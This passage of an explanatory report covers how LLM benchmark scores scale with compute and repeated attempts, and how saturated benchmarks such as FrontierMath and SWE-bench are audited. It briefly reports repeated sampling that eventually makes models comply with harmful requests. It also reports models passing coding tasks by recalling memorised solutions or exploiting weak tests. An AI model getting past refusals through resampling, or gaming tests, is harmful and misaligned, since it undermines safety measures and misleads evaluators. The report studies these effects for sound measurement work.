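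The second step assumes that models with the same loss get the same score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that this holds across different sizes and architectures as long as the models learn from the same data. But in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, at the same training loss, smaller models could outscore larger ones, and scores on school mathematics depended on how the learning rate changed during training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training to follow instructions can change a model's scores substantially without changing the compute used for its initial training. A curve therefore shouldn't mix models from before and after this stage.

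In the two-step method, errors in the predicted loss also carry over to the predicted score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* therefore predicts the score directly from compute, using −log(Q) = A/C^α, where C is training compute and Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If −log(Q) halves with each tenfold increase in compute, a rescaled accuracy of 10% would rise to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models on twelve benchmarks and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

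The formula's forecasts can still be badly wrong if the difficulties are unevenly spread. The next table shows its forecasts for the other three models when it is fitted to the first two, on each of the three benchmarks from the start of this section.

| Benchmark | Forecast scores | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| All problems at difficulty 0 | 13%, 36%, 60% | 50%, 98%, 100% |
| Spread evenly | 54%, 77%, 89% | 50%, 75%, 96% |
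| Half at −4, half at 4 | 69%, 83%, 91% | 50%, 51%, 75% |

The forecasts are good for the evenly spread problems, much too low for the clustered ones and much too high for the split ones. The paper that introduced the formula fits it only to models that score at least 5 points above guessing. That rule would prevent the bad forecast for the clustered benchmark, where the first two models score 0% and 2%, but not the one for the split benchmark. The paper suggests sorting a benchmark's problems by difficulty to find out when to expect predictable scores, but leaves open how the formula relates to the mix of difficulties.

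Instead of fitting a fixed formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue, using the model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for S-shaped curves. However, this method doesn't explain to a benchmark builder why a particular curve bends.

### Fitting groups of similar difficulty

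Xu and colleagues at ByteDance fit a separate curve to each group of problems with similar difficulty, because a benchmark's average loss doesn't determine its score. If two questions have losses of 1.9 and 2.1, the model's average chance of answering correctly is about 14%. If the losses are 0.1 and 3.9, the average loss is still 2.0, but the chances are 90% and 2%, which average 46%. One formula based on average loss can't fit both cases, but it works reasonably well within a group of similar questions.

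The researchers began with eight models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, and sampled 100 answers to every question from each model, so each question had eight success rates. A clustering program grouped questions with similar success rates across the models, with at least ten questions in each group, and set aside questions that fit no group. The researchers then fitted a curve to each group and discarded groups that showed almost no improvement or whose curves seemed unreliable. The remaining questions formed a predictable subset, which included 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro but only 53% of those in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

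They used a smooth curve, calibrated on existing models such as Qwen2-72B, to convert scores on the subset into scores on the whole benchmark. They then forecast a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss to score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Best direct formula | 3.10 | 6.00 |
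| Grouping by difficulty, without the final conversion | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Grouping by difficulty, full method | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The improvement is large, but this test had only one target model. On a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the average error was 3.11 points, and the largest error was 8.11, slightly worse than the best direct formula's largest error of 7.86. The final conversion may also be less reliable for a developer about to train the strongest model so far. The researchers could use Qwen2-72B, which is about as large as their target model, to see how the discarded questions behave at that size, but this developer would have no comparable model to use.

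On the split benchmark, grouping the problems would at least show what the developer can and can't predict. The first two models would give a clear curve for the easy half and two scores near zero for the hard half. The developer would know that the easy half was nearly solved, but not how much compute the hard half required.

### Item Response Scaling Laws

Truong and colleagues avoid this problem when other models have already shown how hard the questions are. They fit a straight line to ability instead of a curve to the score, and then use item response theory to turn ability into a success rate for every question:

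ability = a × log(compute) + b

score = average over all questions of 1 / (1 + exp(−d(ability − difficulty)))

Each question has its own difficulty and discrimination d, while a and b are set for the model family as a whole. The three-benchmark example uses this calculation. On the split benchmark, the first two models' results on the easy half would put their abilities at −4 and −2. A developer who extended the line through those two points, and knew that the other half has a difficulty of 4, would correctly forecast both the plateau and the rise to 75%.

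The researchers tested the method on 6,612 saved copies of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. An earlier project had trained the models on 25 mixtures of data to find out which worked best. All had answered the same 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The main version of the method uses the probability that the model gives to the correct option, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The researchers estimated the questions' difficulties from models trained on five of the mixtures. On models trained on the other 20, they ran an adaptive test of only 50 questions per benchmark.

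They then fitted the line to smaller models and forecast which of any two mixtures would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. The method did about as well on MMLU and the two ARC science benchmarks as the two-step procedure using the same probabilities for every question. It did better than all the alternatives on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. The paper reports using 99.9% fewer questions, but 50 on each of ten benchmarks makes 500, a reduction of 98.7%. Estimating the difficulties also required a full set of answers from the models in the first five mixtures.

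The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used the estimate to predict that model's curve on the harder half with low error. They could also predict curves on ARC Challenge from results on ARC Easy.

The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the uniform difficulty of the questions. An adaptive test can't choose better questions if they are almost interchangeable. The estimated difficulties in BoolQ had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 in ARC Challenge, and the discriminations also varied much less.

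Uniform difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because problems of similar difficulty work well for models near that level. The adaptive tests described earlier tracked progress on HellaSwag well with a different set of models, so the questions may have been a bad match for the very small models in this study.

Benchmark builders can't use the method on a new benchmark until enough models have answered its questions. If every model fails the hardest questions, the method can't forecast when scores on them will rise. Truong and colleagues also warn that difficulties estimated under one testing procedure may not hold under another, and they recommend using the method to supplement ordinary scaling curves.

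### How often forecasts fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, fluctuated too much or rose suddenly.

The 39% figure depends on a strict definition of "predictable". A task counted as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The researchers classed S-shaped rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate. The benchmark with all its problems at difficulty 0 would fail this test, even though ability rose steadily. Difficulty can therefore explain some of the 28 failures, but not the falling scores.

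The choice of tasks also explains much of the difference from the direct formula's 1.5-point error. The researchers measured that error on twelve popular benchmarks and left out models that scored near chance. When they trained models only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and scores on only eight benchmarks rose far enough to fit a curve.

Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the task. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that tested models on CommonsenseQA. In one, the score rose and fell as loss improved, while in the other it followed a clean curve. The first project used fewer answer options, among other differences. One project found no trend on BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The choice of text used to measure loss could even reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation,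 one of two training datasets looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues advise anyone who relies on a scaling law to check it in their own setting. A developer can forecast the largest existing model's score from the scores of the others, then compare the forecast with the actual score. This check has to cover the range of difficulty that the next model will reach. On the evenly spread benchmark, a forecast that works for the third model also works fairly well for the fifth. On the split benchmark, a developer who fitted a flat line to the second and third models would predict the fourth model's score almost perfectly, then miss the fifth's by about 25 points.

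## Fitting curves of score against number of attempts

A model can also raise its score without further training by attempting each problem several times. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that the problem remains unsolved falls exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies that chance by 1 − p. The average failure rate over a benchmark may not fall exponentially, because p varies from problem to problem. The table shows three problems with success rates of 50%, 1% and zero.

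| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 | Average (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The first problem provides most of the gain up to ten attempts, and the second provides almost all of it after that. The third is never solved, so the average cannot exceed 67%. A problem affects this curve mainly when the number of attempts is around 1/p, where p is the chance of solving it in one attempt. Similarly, a problem affects a curve of score against compute mainly when the model's ability is near the problem's difficulty.

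### Estimating pass@k

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts at each problem and count the number c that are correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) is the source of the standard estimator, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) being also where its lack of bias is explained:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. These counts become very large when n is large, so programs calculate the fraction as the product of 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n.

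The simpler method of putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose p is 0.1 and a researcher makes ten attempts. The true pass@10 is 65%. On average, the simpler method gives 49% and the standard estimator gives 65%. The standard estimator works only if n is at least k, so anyone who wants pass@1,000 from 50 attempts has to extrapolate.

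### How exponential curves add up to a power law

The failure rate after k attempts follows a power law if it is proportional to k^(−a) for some constant a. Making ten times as many attempts then divides the failure rate by 10^a. To see how this can happen, let f(p) be the density of problems with success rate p on a single attempt. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over p. When k is large, only problems with small p are still unsolved, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk).

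Now suppose that f(p) is close to Cp^(a−1) near zero, where C is a constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) substitutes z = pk, which gives

average failure ≈ Ck^(−a) × ∫ z^(a−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(a) k^(−a)

The integral from zero to infinity equals Γ(a), which doesn't depend on k, so the failure rate follows a power law with exponent a. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of such problems is also proportional to k^(−a).

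The next table gives average failure rates for three benchmarks that all have a pass@1 of 50%. In the third benchmark, the success rates cluster towards 0% and 100%, with a density of 1/(π√(p(1 − p))).

| Attempts | Every problem at p = 0.5 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 (a = 1) | p bunched at both ends (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
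| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

A score from single attempts therefore can't show how much a model will gain from more of them.

### Power laws in real benchmarks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Pass@k rose from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite with the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. On MATH, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many of the curves roughly followed the formula

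−log(pass@k) = Ak^(−a)

When a model solves nearly all problems, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate, so both follow the same power law. At low scores the two differ, and the fitted exponent may not describe the hardest problems accurately.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this pattern is puzzling because the failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. They confirmed that it does, and traced the power law to the distribution of single-attempt success rates across problems. They also proved the converse of the derivation above, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires the density of these rates to be close to p^(a−1) near zero. The table gives their fitted exponents for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, with the pass@k values that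 the fits imply.

| Parameters | Exponent a | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 0.14% | 16% | 61% |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 0.4% | 23% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.4% | 28% | 74% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 1.7% | 42% | 83% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 1.4% | 42% | 84% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

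The fits are approximate. For the 160-million-parameter model, the formula gives half the measured pass@1 and a pass@10,000 that is slightly too high. Brown and colleagues also observed that curves for models in one family look like copies of each other, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. The resemblance is not exact, because the exponents nearly double from the smallest model to the largest. If the curves were exact copies, the exponents would all be equal, and a smaller model would need a fixed multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach any given score.

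Schaeffer and colleagues found similar curves for attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. The exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the failure rate (the share of requests it still refused) fell faster than a power law. It complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of requests had success rates near zero, which would have slowed the decline.

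Power laws also fail in other ways. Brown and colleagues got a poor fit for a Llama model on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit. On GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved every problem except one whose answer key was wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws are nevertheless common because benchmark designers deliberately include problems with a range of difficulties, and because researchers notice striking patterns more. If this is right, the exponent partly reflects how people choose and publish benchmarks, and a new problem set may not produce a power law.

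### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Measuring pass@10,000 directly on 128 problems takes at least 1.28 million attempts. The usual shortcut is to fit a straight line to pass@k at small k on logarithmic axes, then extend it to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. Some extended lines predicted success rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. The slope can also change as k grows, because moderately hard problems determine it at first and a few very hard ones determine it later.

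They instead fit the distribution of p and calculate pass@k from it. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. To save attempts, they always choose the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests, their forecasts were closer than those of two earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts.

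In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues had 256 attempts to divide among 64 problems and had to forecast pass@1,000. The typical error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues with equal attempts per problem. The earlier method's error fell to 5 points when the attempts were divided the same way as for the new method. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is itself a beta distribution, so the test favoured the new method. A beta distribution also implies that every problem will be solved eventually, so it would forecast a limit of 100% for the three problems at the start of this section, where the actual limit is 67%. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that allows some problems to have a success rate of exactly zero.

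Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that forecasts like these always depend on an assumption about how success rates are distributed across problems. Suppose a researcher makes one attempt at each of a million problems and half succeed. The model might have a 50% chance of solving each problem, in which case pass@2 is 75%, or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, in which case pass@2 is 50%. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish these cases, but testing another million problems once each would not. In general, n attempts per problem determine pass@k up to k = n. For larger k, the results are usually consistent with several values of pass@k.

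Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty using Brown and colleagues' data. They calculated the success counts that 16 attempts per problem would produce with an unlimited supply of similar problems, then found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts that fit those counts. The highest was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on MATH shrank to about 3%.

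A smooth distribution can mislead when one problem is much harder than the rest. In the released GSM8K data, Llama solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. After 100 attempts, the hard problem accounts for practically all the remaining failures. A beta distribution fitted to the whole set understated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85.

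Rough limits on the forecast require no assumption about the distribution. If the failure rate after n attempts is q, then after a larger number of attempts k it lies between q^(k/n) and q. A benchmark with 20% of its problems unsolved after 100 attempts will have between 4% and 20% unsolved after 200. The lower figure applies if all problems are equally hard, and the upper if the remaining problems are impossible. These limits ignore the sampling error in q.

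Extra attempts can't replace extra problems either. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *When More Sampling Hurts* how much repeated attempts at the same problems improve an estimate of the average success rate across a wider pool. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited attempts at one problem estimate that average only as precisely as single attempts at three different problems. A builder should therefore add problems to measure pass@1 more precisely, and add attempts per problem to measure pass@k at large k.

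### How the choice of problems changes the curve

Removing problems that a model never solves raises the whole curve, while adding easy problems raises its start and flattens the rest. The table shows both changes to the original three problems.

| Attempts | Original three | Without the problem at p = 0 | With three more at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% | 56% |
| 10 | 36% | 55% | 68% |
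| 100 | 54% | 82% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 100% | 83% |

For the same model, the gain from 1,000 attempts is 50 points on the original problem set, 74 with the unsolved problem removed and 27 with the easy problems added.

The effect on a real benchmark can be just as large. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed to solve 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Its pass@10,000 is therefore 38%, but it would be 100% if the builder dropped those 87. Zero successes don't prove that a problem is impossible, so the 38% may rise with more attempts.

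Removing a few very hard problems can stop the failure rate from following a power law. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 1,000. If the builder drops the hardest 1% of problems, those with p below 0.01, the rate falls to about 1 in 23 million. After ten attempts, the same change only reduces the rate from 9.1% to 8.2%, so a short test would hardly reveal the difference. Truong and colleagues left out questions with extremely low pass@1 from their study of repeated attempts because such questions don't help separate models. That makes sense for estimating ability, but it removes the problems that make the curve fall slowly after many attempts.

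Filtering also changes the curve. Suppose p is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the builder keeps only problems that the model fails on one attempt. The failure rate after 100 fresh attempts doubles from 1% to 2%, but the exponent stays at 1, because the filter removes hardly any of the hardest problems. If the builder instead keeps only problems that the model solves on one attempt, the exponent rises to 2 and the failure rate after 100 fresh attempts falls to 0.02%.

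Whether a small model with many attempts beats a large one with few can also depend on the choice of problems. Brown and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, giving each the same amount of compute. The smaller model always solved more problems on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests, probably because the smaller model's success rates on many of the programming problems were too close to zero for extra attempts to compensate.

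### Thinking for longer

A reasoning model can also spend extra computation on one long attempt. The formula for pass@k doesn't apply to this case, because each step builds on the previous ones. Pass@k can't fall as attempts increase, but a model that keeps reasoning may abandon a correct answer. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites evidence that with continued reasoning, results can level off or get worse. It also cites work first released in 2024, in which Snell and colleagues found that the best way to divide the computation used for answering depends on a problem's difficulty.

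On the 2025 olympiad, for example, the gains from checking and rewriting proofs depended on a problem's difficulty. Three models became much more reliable on problems within their reach, but none got full marks.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. For tasks such as addition, it models the average length of a correct answer as a power of problem size. Suppose correct answers take about 1,000 tokens on easy problems, 10,000 on medium ones and 100,000 on hard ones. Raising the token limit from 3,000 to 30,000 would then help mainly with the medium problems, and raising it again to 300,000 would help mainly with the hard ones. On a benchmark with only easy problems, longer thinking would appear useless.

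The same study found no clear sign that larger models need shorter answers. For addition, its estimates are consistent with a model ten times larger needing anywhere from about a third as many tokens to more than twice as many. The study measured length only for correct answers, which excludes problems where a model ran out of tokens or gave up, so the results may understate how much thinking the hardest problems require.

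To measure gains by difficulty, a benchmark builder can group the problems by other models' results and plot a separate curve for each group. If the builder instead groups them by the tested model's own short attempts and uses those same attempts as the start of the curve, regression to the mean will exaggerate the hard group's gains.

### Having a correct answer and picking it out

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user who needs one answer also has to know which attempt to trust. Brown and colleagues measured both pass@k and the accuracy of a single chosen answer on MATH, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They chose the single answer in three ways, by majority vote, with a separate model that scores answers, and with a combination of the two. Of these methods,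 the one that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

A majority vote picks the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong, which makes it worse than a single attempt. If the wrong answers were all different, 30% would be enough to win the vote. Bay and Yearick show that, apart from ties, voting can't raise the long-run score above the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct.

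Proof checkers and software tests can often pick out a correct attempt automatically, but mistakes in the tests matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a faulty test accepts 1% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct one has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the supposedly correct solutions supplied with CodeContests through the benchmark's own tests, and some failed on 35 of 122 problems.

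Lucky guesses add up in the same way. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@10 of 94%, so pass@k is a poor measure of ability on multiple-choice tests. Short numerical answers are harder to guess, but a weak model with 10,000 attempts may still guess some. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct answers to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. They didn't do this for the Pythia models on MATH, where checking would matter most because repeated attempts gave the largest gains.

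## Reading a benchmark whose scores are near the top

A model's score curve flattens near the top of a benchmark, whether the model improves through more training or more attempts. The curve would also flatten if models had stopped improving. To tell which has happened, we can convert the scores to log-odds, look at the problems the best models still fail, check the answer keys, and run the same models on harder problems.

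### Log-odds and the true ceiling

The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)). Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, because the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. If all the problems are equally difficult and discriminating, log-odds rise linearly with ability. So if a curve flattens in percentages but stays straight in log-odds, the models are still improving, and the curve is flattening because scores are nearing 100%.

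This only works if we know the floor and ceiling. With a floor f and a ceiling c, the formula becomes ln((s − f)/(c − s)). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the ceiling should be about 93.5%. The table shows the log-odds for this ceiling and two others, with a floor of 25%, the score expected from guessing.

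| Assumed ceiling | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.51 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 0.22, then 0.17 |
| 93.5% | 2.16 | 2.59 | 2.98 | 0.43, then 0.40 |
| 91% | 2.59 | 3.32 | 4.40 | 0.73, then 1.08 |

Progress seems to slow down with the first ceiling, stay nearly steady with the second and speed up with the third. A small error in the estimated share of wrong answer keys can therefore reverse the conclusion.

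Log-odds can also exaggerate gains near the top when problems vary in difficulty. On the evenly spread benchmark in the section on training compute, equal steps in ability raised the score from 50% to 75% and then to 96%. In log-odds, the first gain is 1.1 and the second is about 2.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) in January 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to the QbitAI article.

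In log-odds, these scores are −2.9, −0.8 and 3.7. The gain was 2.1 in the first six months and 4.5 in the next eight, so monthly progress seems to have increased by more than half.

However, the problems changed between the last two scores. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the 12 June revision, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Of the remaining 43, two are public and 41 count towards the score.

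A model can't be expected to match a wrong answer key, so the faulty problems probably held down the earlier scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that several models correctly answered one misstated public problem from the lower tiers as it was worded, but got no credit. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 that counted, and no model got any of them right, then GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 29 sound problems.

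| Date | Reported score | Log-odds | Score on sound problems, if 19 were impossible | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | −2.9 | 8% | −2.4 |
| January 2026 | 31% | −0.8 | 52% | 0.1 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The gains are now 2.5 and 3.6, or about 0.41 and 0.45 a month, so most of the apparent acceleration disappears. The real correction may be smaller, since models may have given the expected answer to some of the faulty problems. A proper comparison would run the January model on the revised problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the revision raised scores across models but left their ranking similar.

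The testing procedure changed too. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after the usual connection timed out. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored 2%, with connection errors on 8 of the 48 problems. Under its rules for that run, Epoch AI generally counted such problems as failures.

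The last score is also imprecise, because 97.6% reflects one failure in 41 problems. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 87% to 99.9%, or from 1.9 to 7.4 in log-odds. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a run that Epoch AI started on 29 September, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, which gives log-odds of 3.3 for 40 out of 41 and 4.4 for a perfect score. Solving the last problem then adds 1.1 units, about half the gain from July 2025 to January 2026.

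Prior access to the problems could also have raised scores, but the FrontierMath results don't suggest that it did. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in the original scored set. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has solutions to and 55% of those kept back. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, we would expect them to do better on the first group.

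The tiers stopped separating problems by difficulty for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4 in the old version, but Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% in the new one. Tier 4 is still much harder for people, but finding Claude Fable 5's limits required a different kind of problem.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They asked models to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), so a model that had nearly finished Tier 4 still had a great deal of room to improve. The gap between its two scores doesn't reflect difficulty alone, however, because Tier 4 asks only for a final answer, while the Erdős benchmark requires a complete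 formal proof.

### Auditing the problems that models fail

As a model solves more of a benchmark, faulty problems make up a growing share of its failures, so the remaining failures are the best place to look for errors in the benchmark. OpenAI found this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code to address it. Hidden tests check whether the change works.

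OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

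They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

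The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 struggled with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is an increase of 0.35 in ordinary log-odds, but 1.25 when the log-odds are calculated with this ceiling, so the flawed tests could explain most of the slowdown.

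GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning showed knowledge of the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about the tasks, over 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

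Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month rise. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, and the total score doesn't show how large each effect is. Rescaling can correct for a known ceiling, but not for one that some models can exceed by remembering the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

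The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken and human engineers identified 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some broken tasks have tests that don't check the whole feature, which makes them too easy to pass. According to the engineers, this was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and another 24.7% had other main faults. If nobody could pass that 24.7%, the ceiling would be about 75%. The best model scored 5 points more than that, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering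 the solution. The share of broken tasks is therefore not enough to calculate a ceiling, and an auditor also has to record whether each fault makes the task harder or easier to pass.

An audit that checks only failures will miss the faults that let wrong answers pass, and its corrections can only raise the score. Checking a random sample of passes as well is safer. OpenAI notes that AI models have made such audits easier, since agents can run the tests and inspect many attempts before an expert makes the final judgement.

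### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks and records 14 properties of each that might affect saturation, such as age, size and answer format. It calls a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again.

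Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 if the gap is much smaller than SE and close to 0 if the gap is much larger. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The index was at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

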